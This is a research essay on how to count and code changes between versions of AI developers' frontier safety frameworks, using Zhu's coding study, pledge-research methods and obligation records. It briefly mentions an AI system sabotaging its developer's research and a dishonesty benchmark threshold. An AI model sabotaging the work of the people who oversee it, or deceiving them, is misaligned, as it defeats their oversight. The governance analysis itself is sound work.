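The codebook has a close parallel to Anthropic's list of expected testing in a farming rule, which requires producers to establish and maintain preventive health care for livestock, "including" suitable species, sufficient feed and appropriate housing. Frantz and Siddiki code the list in that rule as one definitional statement about what the health care includes, with the items joined by AND. If the coder treats Anthropic's list the same way, the provision has four statements, three for the actions and one for the list.

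These are not yet fully atomic. Auditing and assessing each apply to the design and the implementation of the programme, which makes four statements. Sharing covers findings and updates, which makes two more. The list yields another four, because validation covers the results of two exercises, bringing the total to ten. An AUTNES coder would presumably also find ten, since each pairing of a verb with an object is a verb phrase. The red-teamers' two qualifications should stay together, like the farmer's fees, because the same people have to meet both. Splitting them would let Anthropic hire renowned testers for one exercise and competition winners for another.

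The provision also has something like an "or else", since Anthropic will restrict the deployment of models and the training of more capable ones if it cannot show that it meets the criteria. This consequence applies to all four criteria together, so the coder should attach it once to the group. Otherwise, one later change to the consequence would be counted as four.

### One relocation or ten losses

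Version 3.0 of the policy omits the provision. Zhu, who codes by commitment, first coded it as removed, then changed the code to relocated after three repeat runs all matched it to a passage in Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, a companion document. The study's totals group relocations with weakenings and removals, so the provision counts as one loss. The other units of analysis give different counts if a coder treats the whole provision as lost.

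| Unit | Losses |
|---|---|
| Commitment, as Zhu coded it | 1 |
| Sentence, ended by a full stop only | 2 |
| Natural sentence, ended by a semicolon too | 4 |
| Clause, without infinitives | 4 |
| Clause, every verb | 8 |
| Atomic statement, actions split and list kept whole | 4 |
| Atomic statement, everything split | 10 |
| AUTNES statement | 10 |

Three of the rows show four losses each, but not the same four. One of the natural sentences covers actions, and the other three each cover a kind of testing. The clauses leave out most of the actions, and the atomic statements consist of three actions and a list.

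For this version pair, Zhu counts 56 losses and 4 tightenings, for a net count of −52 and a loosening share of 93%. Counting this provision as ten losses instead of one would change the net count to −61 and the share to 94%. The share hardly changes, as with OpenAI's similarly lopsided revision.

Smaller units also let the coder give different codes to different parts of the provision. According to the companion document, Anthropic's security controls are "regularly tested and independently reviewed", so auditing and assessing have plausibly moved there. In the passage that Zhu matched, Anthropic writes that it uses insights from the tests to improve its security but does not say who receives them, so a coder would record the sharing of findings with management as removed. Only part of the list remains. Penetration testing, in which testers try to break into a system, is still included, and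 third-party risk assessments may replace the independent validation, but the sampling-based audit and the demands on the red-teamers' reputation are gone. The four atomic statements could thus yield two relocations, one removal and one weakening.

Version 2.2 required Anthropic only to develop plans for audits, whereas the companion document describes testing and review as current practice. Zhu's codebook ranks a practice stated in the present tense as high as a "must". A coder who accepted the companion document as a full substitute could therefore argue that the duty to test had become firmer while the duty to report had disappeared.

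### Which list items count

Lists raise two questions that are easy to confuse: whether dropping an item is a material change, and whether each item is a unit.

For Zhu, whether dropping an item from a list is a material change depends on the words that introduce the list. Items after "including" define the scope of a commitment, so dropping one is material. Items after "for example", "e.g." or "such as" only illustrate the commitment, which stands without them. This is consistent with a principle Zhu takes from *Reading Law*, a treatise by Antonin Scalia and Bryan Garner, that a list after "include" is presumed not to be exhaustive. The commitment may also cover unnamed items, but it still covers the named ones.

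The criterion just before "Audits" contains both kinds of list. In it, Anthropic promises to follow security standards that address risks "such as" the disclosure of sensitive information and tampering with accounts. It then uses "This includes" to introduce five areas of work, among them access controls and software supply chain security. Under Zhu's rule, deleting the reference to tampering would be a rewording, while deleting supply chain security would be a loosening.

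Drafters don't always choose these words with such care. In the same policy, a provision on monitoring has a list that begins "Process examples include", which contains both signals. The list seems to be illustrative, because the items it includes are examples. The list in "Audits" follows "We expect this to include", so it defines scope, but "expect" ranks below "will" on Zhu's scale of obligation strength. Dropping the red-team tests from that list would have materially loosened a fairly soft promise.

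The coder must still decide how many units a list contains. An illustrative item should never be a unit, since deleting it changes nothing that the developer has to do. The coder can treat a list that defines scope as one statement or count each item separately, as the Manifesto Project's coders do. Suppose that Anthropic had kept the "Audits" provision, dropped the sampling-based audit and the red-team tests from its list, and added a yearly inspection of the company's data centres. The coder would record one mixed change under the first convention, or two removals and one addition under the second. Either convention works if the coder applies it to every list in both versions, including lists that the developer has turned from bullet points into prose.

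### Opposed changes and detailed drafting

Grammatical units help mainly by letting a coder separate opposing changes within a sentence, as the clause coder did with the invented sentence about evaluations every three months. Atomic statements also let the coder state which component of each rule has changed.

Some changes remain mixed even after the coder has split the text into single rules. If "We will test every model once a year" becomes "We will test our most capable models every month", both versions have one actor and one action, but the object has narrowed and the frequency has risen. A coder could code each component separately, but would then be counting components instead of rules.

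The drawback of counting atomic statements is that it gives detailed drafting more weight than terse drafting. The criterion after "Audits" in version 2.2 requires Anthropic to document how its models will meet the other criteria even when a partner company hosts them. It has the same rank as "Audits" and arguably a wider reach, since it extends the whole standard to other companies' systems. Yet it contains only one action, "document", and so makes one atomic statement, against four or ten for "Audits". If Anthropic dropped both criteria, the count would make the loss on audits look far larger than the loss on partners.

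Comparisons between developers have the same problem. A developer that writes only "We will audit our security programme" can lose only one statement. One that also explains what the audit will involve seems to loosen its framework more when it abandons the practice and to tighten it more when it introduces the practice. A developer that condenses ten specific statements into one general sentence may appear to have made nine removals, even if the general sentence still covers everything. Zhu notes that splitting one commitment into three also mechanically raises the share of changes that a developer's own account of a revision fails to identify, if the account describes changes only by broad class.

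Record-keeping can limit the problems caused by the choice of unit. Frantz and Siddiki advise coders to give each statement an identifier that shows its place in the document and its links to other statements. A researcher who does this can count atomic statements first and then count the provisions in which at least one statement has become looser. The "Audits" provision would contribute up to ten losses to the first count and one to the second. A researcher who recorded only one loss for the provision could not recover the first count without going back to both texts.

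## Discrete commitments

If the unit is the commitment, a coder need not count the "Audits" provision as ten losses. A commitment is a statement in which the developer commits itself to a practice, at any strength from "must" to "may". It is a unit of meaning, so the coder counts the separate things the developer said it would do, regardless of how many verbs or sentences it used. That number is often unclear. Researchers who study election promises and international summits have worked on the same problem for decades, and a coder of safety frameworks can borrow from their rules.

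### Testable pledges

The Manifesto Project measures how much of its programme a party devotes to each topic, whereas pledge researchers identify the promises and check whether the party kept them. Pomper's 1968 study of parties in the United States was one of the earliest of this kind, and researchers elsewhere later used their own definitions of a pledge. Thomson, Royed and colleagues (2016) brought this work under one definition in *The Fulfillment of Parties’ Election Pledges*. Their manuscript covers 18,743 pledges from 54 election campaigns in 12 countries, and the published article covers over 20,000 pledges from 57 campaigns.

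Thomson and colleagues define a pledge as a commitment to one specific action or outcome, where researchers can later check whether it happened. Soft wording such as "we support" or "we favor" qualifies if the party backs the action unequivocally. Even a firm "we will" does not qualify if nobody could test the result, so they reject a promise to ensure that the government "shows respect for families" as rhetoric.

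Coders still disagree about what counts as a pledge. Nine researchers separately marked the pledges in part of the Canadian Conservatives' 2008 manifesto and found 99 between them. On average, a pair of researchers had 74% of those 99 in common. In another test, seven researchers judged from supplied evidence whether the parties had kept 40 pledges, and pairs agreed 93% of the time. The two figures use different formulas, but coders seem to find it easier to judge whether a pledge was kept than to identify pledges in the first place.

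Requiring commitments to be testable makes sense in a study of promise-keeping, because an untestable pledge can't be checked. In a study of revisions, it can lead coders to record a removal when a commitment has only become vaguer. xAI's framework of December 2025 had a deployment criterion that anyone with access to the model could test, a dishonesty rate below one in two on a benchmark called MASK. The June 2026 version, as Zhu transcribes it, has only a general statement that xAI applies acceptance criteria to each risk. A coder who counts only testable statements would record this edit as a removal and the reverse edit as an addition. If the study leaves additions out of its loosening share, as Zhu's does, it will count moves towards vagueness but not moves towards precision.

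Pledge researchers also needed a rule for when two parties had made the same promise. Thomson and colleagues call two pledges similar if keeping one would at least partly keep the other, so a cut in a tax rate from 20% to 15% is similar to a cut from 20% to 17.5%. This test could help a coder compare versions of a framework, because it can also show whether a change tightened or loosened a commitment. A developer that evaluates its models every three months also keeps a promise to evaluate them every six, but not the reverse, so Anthropic's move from three months to six was a loosening. The test can't classify a mixed change as either, because a developer could keep either version of the promise and still break part of the other.

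### How the G7 researchers divide a sentence

The G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto has reported every year since 1996 on whether governments keep the commitments they make at G7 summits. According to the group, George von Furstenberg and Joseph Daniels pioneered its concept of a commitment, and Ella Kokotsis codified it. The current rules are in the Global Governance Program's *Compliance Coding Manual for International Institutional Commitments* (2026). A commitment must be discrete, precise, politically binding and about the future. It must also bind the summit's own members, a criterion called "we-ness" in the manual.

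Whether a statement is binding depends largely on its verb. "Will", "agree" and "intend to" signal a commitment, "encourage" and "should" sometimes do, and "welcome" and "urge" do not.

To decide how many commitments a statement contains, the coder distinguishes instruments (the actions governments will take) from outcomes (what they want to achieve). The manual's standard example is a pledge to reduce dependence on imported energy through conservation and the development of alternative sources. It counts as two commitments because it has two instruments, even though they serve one outcome. In an earlier edition of the manual, Kirton, Kokotsis and colleagues (2016) ask whether the coder would use different criteria to judge compliance with each instrument. By that test, OpenAI's promise of external research and government access is two commitments, because a coder would look for academics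 in one case and for public agencies in the other.

Coders generally divide a sentence at "and", unless the two parts are very similar in substance. They don't divide it at "or", because the governments can keep the promise by doing either part. A list after "including" doesn't automatically produce separate commitments, so a promise to tackle terrorist financing that names seven sources of money counts as one commitment. Coders may divide a statement only once, so a statement with two instruments and three outcomes has two commitments, not six.

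Unlike the Manifesto Project's quasi-sentences, a commitment can also span consecutive sentences if they are tightly linked. Anthropic's promise of a yearly third-party review and the sentence limiting that review to procedure could therefore form a single unit.

These rules have changed. The G7 Research Group's *Background on Compliance Assessments*, which describes the method for the 1996 Lyon summit, counts several measures towards one target as a single commitment, so the energy pledge would count once. "Should" was a full commitment verb in 2016 but only a possible one in the Global Governance Program's 2020 edition. The program reports 128 commitments for Lyon and 150 for the 2025 summit in Kananaskis. A reader would need to know that the researchers counted both summits by the same rules before concluding that leaders promised more in 2025.

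### Which statements Zhu counts

Zhu's *Silent Revision*, a preprint from September 2026, is the fullest application of this unit to AI. Zhu mainly examines how much of a revision a reader could learn from the developer's own changelog or announcement. Developers had published such an account for 392 of the material changes. These accounts failed to identify 252 of the changes (64%) individually or by class and direction, and left out 118 (30%) altogether. The unidentified share falls to 49% when Zhu counts by section. The accounts failed to identify 70% of loosenings and 52% of tightenings, a comparison that required Zhu to record the direction of every change.

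A statement counts as a commitment if its grammatical subject is the developer, or a named role within the company, and its verb expresses commitment. These verbs range from "must" and "will" through "intend" and "aim" to "may", "could" and "consider". Conditional promises and practices stated in the present tense, such as "we test", also count. Zhu excludes descriptions of risks, definitions, other parties' duties and reports of past evaluations.

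This is broader than either precedent because it has no test of precision and includes "may", which is not on the G7 manual's list of commitment verbs. For example, xAI's sentence about what it "may also provide" has its own row in Zhu's data. The breadth helps in a study of revisions because a promise that changes from "will" to "may" stays in the data as one weakened commitment.

The rows don't always follow the inclusion rule. In one of Zhu's training examples, Google DeepMind promised to update its safety case, a structured argument that a model is safe enough, but the subject of the sentence is the safety case, not the company. Another row contains DeepMind's definition of a capability level, although the rule excludes definitions. Including both seems right, since both affect what DeepMind has to do, but a coder who applied the rule literally would leave them out.

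Zhu's printed codebook also has no general rule for dividing statements, a subject that takes up much of the Toronto manual's guidance on commitments. One row from version 2.2 of Anthropic's RSP, headed "Monitoring pretraining", contains at least four promises. Anthropic would not train models above a certain capability level without the ASL-3 Security Standard, would compare each model's capabilities with that level during training, would pause if the model reached it, and would prepare staff for such pauses. A coder who asked whether each promise needs its own criteria would probably find three or four commitments. Zhu counts one, and codes its change in version 3.0 as one loosening. In that version, Anthropic promises to delay development only while it has a significant lead over its competitors.

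### Tracing a commitment into the next version

For each version pair, the coder takes each commitment in the earlier text and looks for the passage in the later text that covers the same category and object. Zhu has nine categories. Six concern evidence about risk: what the developer evaluates, when, by what method and with which outsiders, what it discloses, and what it must do in response to a result. The other three are governance, security and mitigation. The passages still match if a number, the position or the wording has changed. The coder then looks in the later text for commitments with no match in the earlier one, and assigns each commitment one of six outcomes.

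| Outcome | When it applies | In the totals |
|---|---|---|
| Retained | nothing material has changed | no change |
| Strengthened | more demanding in some respect, less in none | tightening |
| Weakened | less demanding in some respect, even if more in another | loosening |
| Removed | no counterpart in the later version | loosening |
| Relocated | survives only in a companion document or non-binding recommendations | loosening |
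| Added | no counterpart in the earlier version | separate |

Most loosenings weaken a commitment without removing it. Of the 187 loosenings in revisions for which the developer published an account, 148 are weakenings, 31 are removals and 8 are relocations. Whether a commitment counts as weakened or removed depends on how readily the coder accepts a provision in the new version as its counterpart. Version 2.2 of the RSP required a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold rise in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better methods) or six months of accumulated improvements. Zhu first coded this trigger as removed, but recoded it as weakened after accepting version 3.0's schedule of a risk report every three to six months as its counterpart. The trigger counts as one loosening either way, but a coder who rejected the match might also have to count the new schedule as an addition.

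Zhu's examples make the six dimensions of a material change, from scope to consequence, easier to recognise. Meta narrowed the scope of its framework in March 2025, when it replaced the file without a new version label and stopped covering models that only match the frontier. xAI changed the actor when it replaced a commitment to have outsiders red-team its safeguards. DeepMind reduced the strength of an obligation when it changed "will be updated" to "may be updated if deemed necessary" in the next version's statement about its safety case.

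One material change can include several edits, as DeepMind's revision of its capability level shows. In version 2.0, a model reached the level if it "can or has been used" to accelerate AI progress substantially, for example to twice the 2020–2024 rate. In version 3.0, someone must already have used the model this way, and DeepMind compares progress with "historical rates" without giving a figure. In the note on this row, Zhu mentions only the removal of the figure. The removal of "can" seems more important, because under the old wording DeepMind might have had to act before anyone used the model for this purpose. These two edits and the change to the baseline years together form a single loosening.

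To judge the strength of an obligation, Zhu uses a ladder with four rungs:

1. must, will, commit to, or a practice in the present tense
2. intend to, aim to, expect to
3. may, could, consider
4. recommend, encourage

Moving a commitment to another rung is a material change, but replacing "must" with "will" is a rewording because both words are on the same rung. The ladder extends the distinction between mandatory and permissive words in Scalia and Garner's *Reading Law*. Placing the present tense on the top rung is debatable. Zhu puts it there because policy documents use it for standing commitments, but a developer that wrote "we test our models every quarter" and then stopped could claim it had only described its practice at the time. The ladder has no rung for "should", although the South Korean company Naver used the word in its 2024 framework to call for periodic reviews of language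 models.

Zhu rejected using the ladder alone because it would miss changes to scope, actor or consequence, which make up most of the material changes in the corpus. Counting every edit would have mixed changes of duty with changes of wording. Zhu also rejected scoring each version against an external list of quality criteria, because this would measure a framework's quality and miss changes to commitments outside the list.

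### Counts for twelve revisions

Zhu traced twelve of the nineteen version pairs, which produced 710 rows. Each row is one commitment in one version pair, so a commitment that xAI kept through several revisions appears several times.

| Version pair | Traced | Loosened | Tightened | Added | Loosening share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | 73 | 47 | 10 | 22 | 82% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | 69 | 56 | 4 | 26 | 93% |
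| OpenAI Beta to 2 | 41 | 30 | 2 | 10 | 94% |
| DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | 33 | 17 | 7 | 8 | 71% |
| DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | 39 | 6 | 10 | 11 | 38% |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 | 49 | 11 | 13 | 57 | 46% |
| Microsoft 1 to February 2026 | 40 | 9 | 4 | 8 | 69% |
| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | 17 | 11 | 4 | 9 | 73% |
| xAI 10 to 20 February 2025 | 42 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| xAI February to August 2025 | 42 | 17 | 10 | 7 | 63% |
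| xAI August to December 2025 | 43 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 25% |
| xAI December 2025 to June 2026 | 48 | 24 | 10 | 10 | 71% |

In Zhu's pooled data, 230 of 306 traced material changes (75%) loosen, remove or relocate a commitment. The two columns in the table add up to 307 because Zhu counts 24 traced changes for DeepMind's version 3.0 in one place and 23 in another. The counts may differ because one of that revision's seven tightenings has no predecessor in version 2.0. The pooled share rounds to 75% with either total.

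Loosening accounts for 75% of the changes but a much smaller share of the commitments. Zhu traced 536 commitments from earlier versions. Developers loosened 230 of them (43%), tightened 76 (14%) and left the other 230 materially unchanged.

Anthropic's two revisions contain 103 of the 230 loosenings. Excluding Anthropic lowers the loosening share to 67%, while excluding any other single developer leaves it between 73% and 78%. Loosenings are the majority in nine of the twelve pairs, although one of the nine, xAI's revision of February 2025, contains only one material change. The share does not include additions. Naver's additions are less certain because its 2024 framework survives in English only as a summary page, so some commitments that seem new may have been in the full text.

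Seven version pairs are missing from the table. For five of them, Anthropic published a redline, a marked-up comparison that shows every edit, so no change could be silent and Zhu saw no need to trace them. That is a good reason to leave them out of a study of disclosure, but they could still contain tightenings that would lower the share. The one revision of the five that Zhu traced separately, from version 3.0 to 3.1, has none. The other two missing pairs are Anthropic's revision from 2.0 to 2.1 and DeepMind's from 1.0 to 2.0.

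### Meta's high-risk threshold

Meta sorts its models by risk as moderate, high or critical. In version 1.1 of its *Frontier AI Framework*, the moderate and high thresholds depend on how much a model would help someone carry out a threat scenario, and the measure for a high-risk model is "Do not release". In version 2, from April 2026, Meta changed the measure to "Deploy with mitigations" and listed the change in its changelog.

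The new text both lets Meta deploy a high-risk model and sets a stricter standard of proof, although the labels alone suggest a plain loosening. Under the old text, which Zhu transcribes, Meta would not release such a model externally and would work to reduce its risk to a moderate level. Under the new text, Meta can deploy the model if it has defined, implemented and validated mitigations that bring the risk down to moderate or lower. An external release also requires strong additional evidence that these mitigations withstand adversarial attacks. Zhu codes the commitment as weakened and flags it as mixed, so it counts as one loosening in the totals.

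Zhu's reading of this change as a loosening seems more natural than reading it as mostly a tightening, since Meta itself chose to replace the words "Do not release". The argument for a loosening is that a ban gives outsiders a simple rule to hold Meta to, while under the new provision Meta judges whether its own evidence is strong enough. The argument for a tightening is that the old text already called for mitigations that would reduce the risk to moderate, and a model at that level was presumably no longer subject to the ban. If so, Meta could always have released a mitigated model, and version 2 only sets out the evidence it needs.

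The decision makes little difference to the count for this revision. As coded, Meta has 11 loosenings and 13 tightenings, a loosening share of 46%. The share would be 42% if the change counted as a tightening, and 44% if the coder split it into a loosening and a tightening. The rule matters more across the whole corpus. Counting all the mixed changes as tightenings would lower the pooled share from 75% to 58%, which is still a majority.

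Zhu's comparison starts from a text that Meta had already altered. When Meta replaced the file in March 2025, it changed "a catastrophic outcome" to "a threat scenario" in the condition for withholding a model. Zhu judges this edit to be material but records it separately from the twelve version pairs.

Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), the post that introduced version 2, describes that version as "more rigorous". A loosening share of 46% is not enough to judge this claim, because most of the changes are new commitments. Meta added 57, more than the 49 that Zhu traced from version 1.1. Some of the new ones probably concern loss of control, one of three risk domains in Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, up from two in version 1.1.

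### Who did the coding

Zhu designed the measure, wrote the codebook and made the final decision on every disputed row. Claude models from Anthropic assisted with the first pass through all 710 rows. They also did three repeat runs, recoded 249 disputed rows blind and did a second coding of a sample of fifty. Zhu was the only human coder, which Zhu calls the study's most consequential limitation.

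The models largely agreed on the outcomes, but models from one family may misread a passage in the same way, and all of them applied a codebook written by someone who had a hypothesis about the result. The models were also developed by Anthropic, whose revisions account for 45% of the loosenings. Nothing suggests that this affected the codes, and favouritism towards Anthropic would presumably have lowered that figure. Zhu has released the coding materials, so other researchers could test for shared misreadings and favouritism using human coders or another company's models.

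Zhu's later corrections show that the early checks missed many errors. In the first review, Zhu examined 244 rows individually and changed four outcomes, then spot-checked 45 of the other 466, changed one, and accepted the rest. After the repeat runs revealed more disagreements, Zhu changed 43 outcomes. The loosening share fell only from 77% to 75%, probably in part because correcting "removed" to "weakened" doesn't change the total.

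None of these checks tested the choice of units. The repeat runs started from the existing list of commitments, so they show only that the models would code those commitments in much the same way. Another coder might well have drawn up a different list, because there was no rule for dividing statements.

### Commitments of unequal weight

Equal weighting can hide large differences between commitments. In the first version of its RSP, Anthropic committed to pause scaling its models, delay deploying them, or both if its safety procedures fell behind. In version 2.0 it promised instead to "act promptly to reduce interim risk" until the required safeguards were in place. Microsoft used to promise to discuss improvements to its framework every six months, and now promises to do so at least every twelve. Zhu records one loosening for each company, though few readers would consider the two equally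 important.

The ladder of obligation strength doesn't solve this, because the coder uses it only to compare a commitment with its own earlier version. Dropping a sentence about what a developer "may" publish counts as removing one commitment, and so does dropping a sentence about what it "must" do before a release. A revision that removes one "must" and raises two statements from "may" to "intend to" would have one loosening and two tightenings. Its loosening share would be 33%, so the framework would appear to have become stricter.

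Giving the weaker statements less weight would change the result. In this example, the loosening share would be 67% if each "may" counted a quarter as much as a "must", and 50% if it counted half as much.

The Toronto researchers have experimented with weights for years. In 2000 Diana Juricevic devised a scheme, published by the G7 Research Group, that scores a commitment 0 if it maintains the status quo, 0.5 if it launches an initiative through another organisation and 1 if the G7 launches the initiative itself. A passage that John Kirton added to the Global Governance Program's manual in March 2026 bases the weight on the verb and the strength of the action. It classes promises to "adopt" or "implement" something as ambitious, but not promises to "continue" or "consider" it.

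Kirton's example shows how a weight can be mistaken for a finding. Of twenty priority commitments from the Kananaskis summit, twelve were ambitious, and members' average compliance with them was 78%. Kirton halved the scores of the other eight, which gave an average of 35%, and combined the two groups into an adjusted score of 61%. He then concluded that governments had complied far better with the ambitious commitments. But the halving created most of the gap between 78% and 35%. Average compliance with all twenty was 75% before the adjustment, so the other eight must have averaged about 70%.

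Weights based on verbs would also fail to distinguish Anthropic's commitment to pause from Microsoft's commitment to discuss, because Anthropic's "we commit to" and Microsoft's "we will" are both on the top rung of Zhu's ladder.

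## Obligations and the definitions they rest on

Anthropic's promise to pause and Microsoft's promise to hold a discussion differ in what each company must do, when it must do it and what follows. Developers often state these details outside the sentence that makes the promise. An obligation consists of a duty's bearer, action, trigger and consequence, wherever the developer states them.

A commitment is a statement, so the number of commitments depends partly on how often a developer repeats itself. In version 2.2 of its RSP, Anthropic promises to act promptly to reduce risk if it cannot immediately put the required ASL-3 safeguards in place. The sentence appears word for word in both the executive summary and section 6.2. A coder could list two commitments, and would then record a removal if the next version had no summary, even though Anthropic's obligation would be the same.

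Obligations are also the parts of a policy that a developer can violate. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) notes that California can fine a developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, though the law leaves unclear what counts as a violation. Deciding that would presumably require reading each obligation together with the definitions and exceptions that limit it.

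### Building an obligation record

An obligation record is a form with six fields: bearer, action, trigger, scope, consequence and exceptions. The fields resemble the components of the Institutional Grammar, but the coder fills them from the whole document instead of a single statement. This takes four steps:

1. Find an action that the developer says it takes, will take or will refrain from. It may be in a table cell or a footnote.
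2. Collect every passage in which the same bearer takes the same action towards the same thing. If the passages give different triggers, keep both and mark the conflict.
3. Look up each defined term, cross-reference and footnote in those passages, and write what it means into the field it affects.
4. Mark any field that the developer leaves blank or to its own discretion.

The fourth step will produce many marks. Stelling and colleagues found that most developers use phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major actions such as pausing development, and often leave unclear who makes the final decision. A blank field is still worth recording, since the policy's next version may fill it.

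The duty to protect model weights in version 2.2 of the RSP shows how scattered the parts can be.

| Field | Content | Where Anthropic states it |
|---|---|---|
| Bearer | Anthropic; the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the protection is sufficient | section 4.3 |
| Action | protect the weights against most attackers, by meeting four criteria | section 4.2 |
| Trigger | a model can significantly help people with basic technical training to make weapons of mass destruction, or can fully automate an entry-level Anthropic researcher's work, or Anthropic cannot rule this out | sections 2 and 3.3, Appendix C |
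| Scope | attackers from hacktivists to the company's own employees | section 4.2 |
| Consequence | if Anthropic cannot show that it meets the standard, it restricts deployment and further scaling | sections 4.3 and 6.2 |
| Exceptions | some insiders, state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, and about ten very well-resourced other groups | section 4.2 and footnote 11 |

To compare two versions, the coder pairs records with the same bearer and action, then checks the other fields for differences. An earlier trigger or a wider scope tightens the obligation, and a new exception loosens it. The coder also notes which edit caused each difference, because one edit can alter several records.

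Comparing obligations instead of sentences can keep a coder from recording a lost obligation when it has only moved. In version 1.1 of its framework, Meta (2025) wrote that it would "stop development" of a model with critical risk that it could not mitigate, and would take the measures in its table of thresholds. In the matching sentence of version 2, Meta mentions only the measures in the table. A coder comparing sentences would record a loosening, but the duty to stop may still be in the new table, so a coder comparing obligations has to check there first.

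### Counting binding words

Obligation records take a long time to build, so a faster substitute is attractive. RegData, a project that Omar Al-Ubaydli and Patrick McLaughlin started at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, estimates the amount of US federal regulation by counting five expressions in the Code of Federal Regulations: "shall", "must", "may not", "required" and "prohibited". A program can count them in millions of words and will always get the same result. The total is a reasonable proxy for the number of restrictions in a body of law whose drafters mostly use these words to impose duties.

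Safety frameworks don't follow this convention. Section 4.3 of Anthropic's version 2.2, on deciding whether safeguards are sufficient, contains "required" six times and none of the other four expressions that RegData counts. Five of the six are part of the name "Required Safeguards" and the sixth is in the phrase "the showing required above", so none of them creates a duty. The section's actual duties, such as sharing the decision with the board and restricting deployment if the safeguards fall short, all use "will", which RegData doesn't count.

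Adding "will" to the list of modal words would help with Anthropic but not with developers that write in the present tense. Meta's version 1.1 contains the sentence "we conduct red teaming exercises once a model achieves certain levels of performance", in the context of cyber, chemical and biological risks. The sentence has a bearer, an action, a trigger and a scope, but no modal word. If Meta changed "conduct" to "must conduct", the count would rise by one, although both phrases rank highest on Zhu's ladder of obligation strength. A program could instead look for present-tense verbs after "we", but it would also pick up "we believe" and "we recognize".

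The five expressions do not always state an obligation. Meta uses "may not" to say that some theoretical risks "may not plausibly be presented" by the technology it is building. The section of its framework where Meta says it will not release a high-risk model contains none of the five.

A bigger problem for a study of revisions is that a duty can change while its binding words stay the same. Anthropic's footnote on insiders, DeepMind's definition of research acceleration and Meta's sentence on non-release all changed between versions. None contained any of the five expressions before or after the change, and each contained "will" the same number of times in both versions.

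### Anthropic's footnote on insiders

Anthropic's ASL-3 Security Standard lists "internal employees" among the attackers it covers, and a footnote limits that term. The footnote changed between versions 2.1 and 2.2, but the sentence in the main text did not. In version 2.1, Anthropic promised controls against "most insider risk" and excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". In version 2.2, it promises controls against "basic insider risk" and excludes all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones.

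Anthropic defines a "sophisticated" insider as one who has persistent access to systems that process model weights, or who can request temporary access. An employee with no special skill therefore counts as sophisticated if their job gives them access. The exclusion used to depend on an insider's skill and backing, and it now also covers the people who could most easily take the weights. The definitions of "basic" and "sophisticated" seem to overlap, since an employee who could request access but hasn't fits both. Under another footnote, the Responsible Scaling Officer or the chief executive resolves unintentional ambiguities of this kind.

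On its history page, Anthropic calls the change a "minor revision". In the changelog, it argues that the models in question don't warrant protection against these insiders. For weapons, it is concerned about large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which is more likely to result from a jailbreak (a prompt that defeats the safeguards) than from a theft. For automated research, it is mainly concerned that the AI system itself will sabotage the company's work. The change is a loosening because the standard requires less of Anthropic than before, even if the safety argument is good.

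At least nine duties in version 2.2 depend on what the standard requires. Anthropic has to

- protect the weights of models that reach the thresholds
- evaluate whether its protection is sufficient
- document how models meet the standard when a partner hosts them
- write a report arguing that it has met the standard
- review and re-approve the safeguards at least once a year
- restrict deployment and scaling if it cannot show that it meets the standard
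- find interim measures that give the same assurance, or else delete the weights
- refrain from training equally or more capable models until the standard is in place
- aim to meet the standard, or come close, by the time a model can do a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours.

Each of these is now easier to satisfy or less likely to apply. Nine is not the only defensible count, because another coder might merge some of them or split the deletion of weights from the interim measures. The footnote doesn't affect Anthropic's duty to notify the US government if a model needs more than the basic ASL-2 protection, because it doesn't change which models need it.

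None of this is in Zhu's totals, which leave out the redlined revisions.

### OpenAI's exception for derived models

A footnote in OpenAI's version 2 exempts derived models from additional safety measures. Zhu describes it as covering distilled, fine-tuned and quantised models. Distilling means training a smaller model to imitate a larger one, fine-tuning means training an existing model further, and quantising means storing a model's weights with less precision.

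The footnote was new in version 2, so a coder who matches sentences would record it as an addition, and a study that excludes additions from its loosening share would not count it. In an obligation record, it is a loosening because it adds an exception to an existing duty. Zhu codes it as a loosening, although its grammatical subject is models, not OpenAI.

The number of duties the exception affects depends on what "safety measures" means. If the phrase covers only safeguards, the coder could count one duty, or three if the safeguards for biological and chemical risks, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement count separately. If it also covers testing, the number doubles to two or six. The exception probably matters most for fine-tuned models, because further training, unlike quantising, can add dangerous knowledge that the original model lacked. The exception applies only "ordinarily", so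 OpenAI decides which derived models are unusual enough to need more safety measures.

### DeepMind's missing number

Google DeepMind's definition of its first level of research acceleration specifies when a model reaches that level but imposes no obligation. Version 3.0 dropped the definition's only number, "e.g. 2x".

Zhu uses the removal of the number as a training example of a loosening, which seems to conflict with Zhu's rule that dropping an example after "e.g." is not material. One reply is that the number was the only measurable part of the definition, so removing it changed the policy's rule. The revision still counts as a loosening without that argument, because DeepMind also deleted the words "can or".

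It is harder to judge the effect of changing the baseline from the 2020–2024 rate to "historical rates". If historical rates include the years before 2020, and AI progress was slower then, the new baseline is lower and a model would reach the level sooner. If they include the years after 2024, the baseline may be higher. In the announcement Zhu quotes, DeepMind said it had "sharpened" its definitions but did not say whether this made the level easier or harder to reach.

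The effect of changing a definition is easier to measure when the definition rests on numbers. In Anthropic's version 2.2, a model reaches the higher of two research thresholds if it could compress two years of average progress into one. Anthropic estimates average yearly progress in a footnote as 4.2 (more computing power) × 2.8 (better algorithms) × 3 (improvements after training), or about 35-fold. Two years of progress is 35², which Anthropic rounds to 1,000-fold. If a later version changed the factor for improvements after training, an informal estimate, from 3 to 2, yearly progress would be 23.5-fold and the implied threshold about 550-fold. A coder could then say that the duties would start earlier, and by how much.

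Stelling and colleagues make a similar point about risk tolerance, the maximum risk a developer will accept. With an explicit limit as a reference point, outsiders can see when a policy is weakened, but all twelve developers scored below 25% on defining one.

DeepMind attaches security and deployment measures to its capability levels, and it must test models to see whether they have reached one. The changed definition therefore affects at least three duties, but only at this level. Duties at DeepMind's other levels, such as those for biological or cyber risks, stay the same.

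### Meta's two triggers

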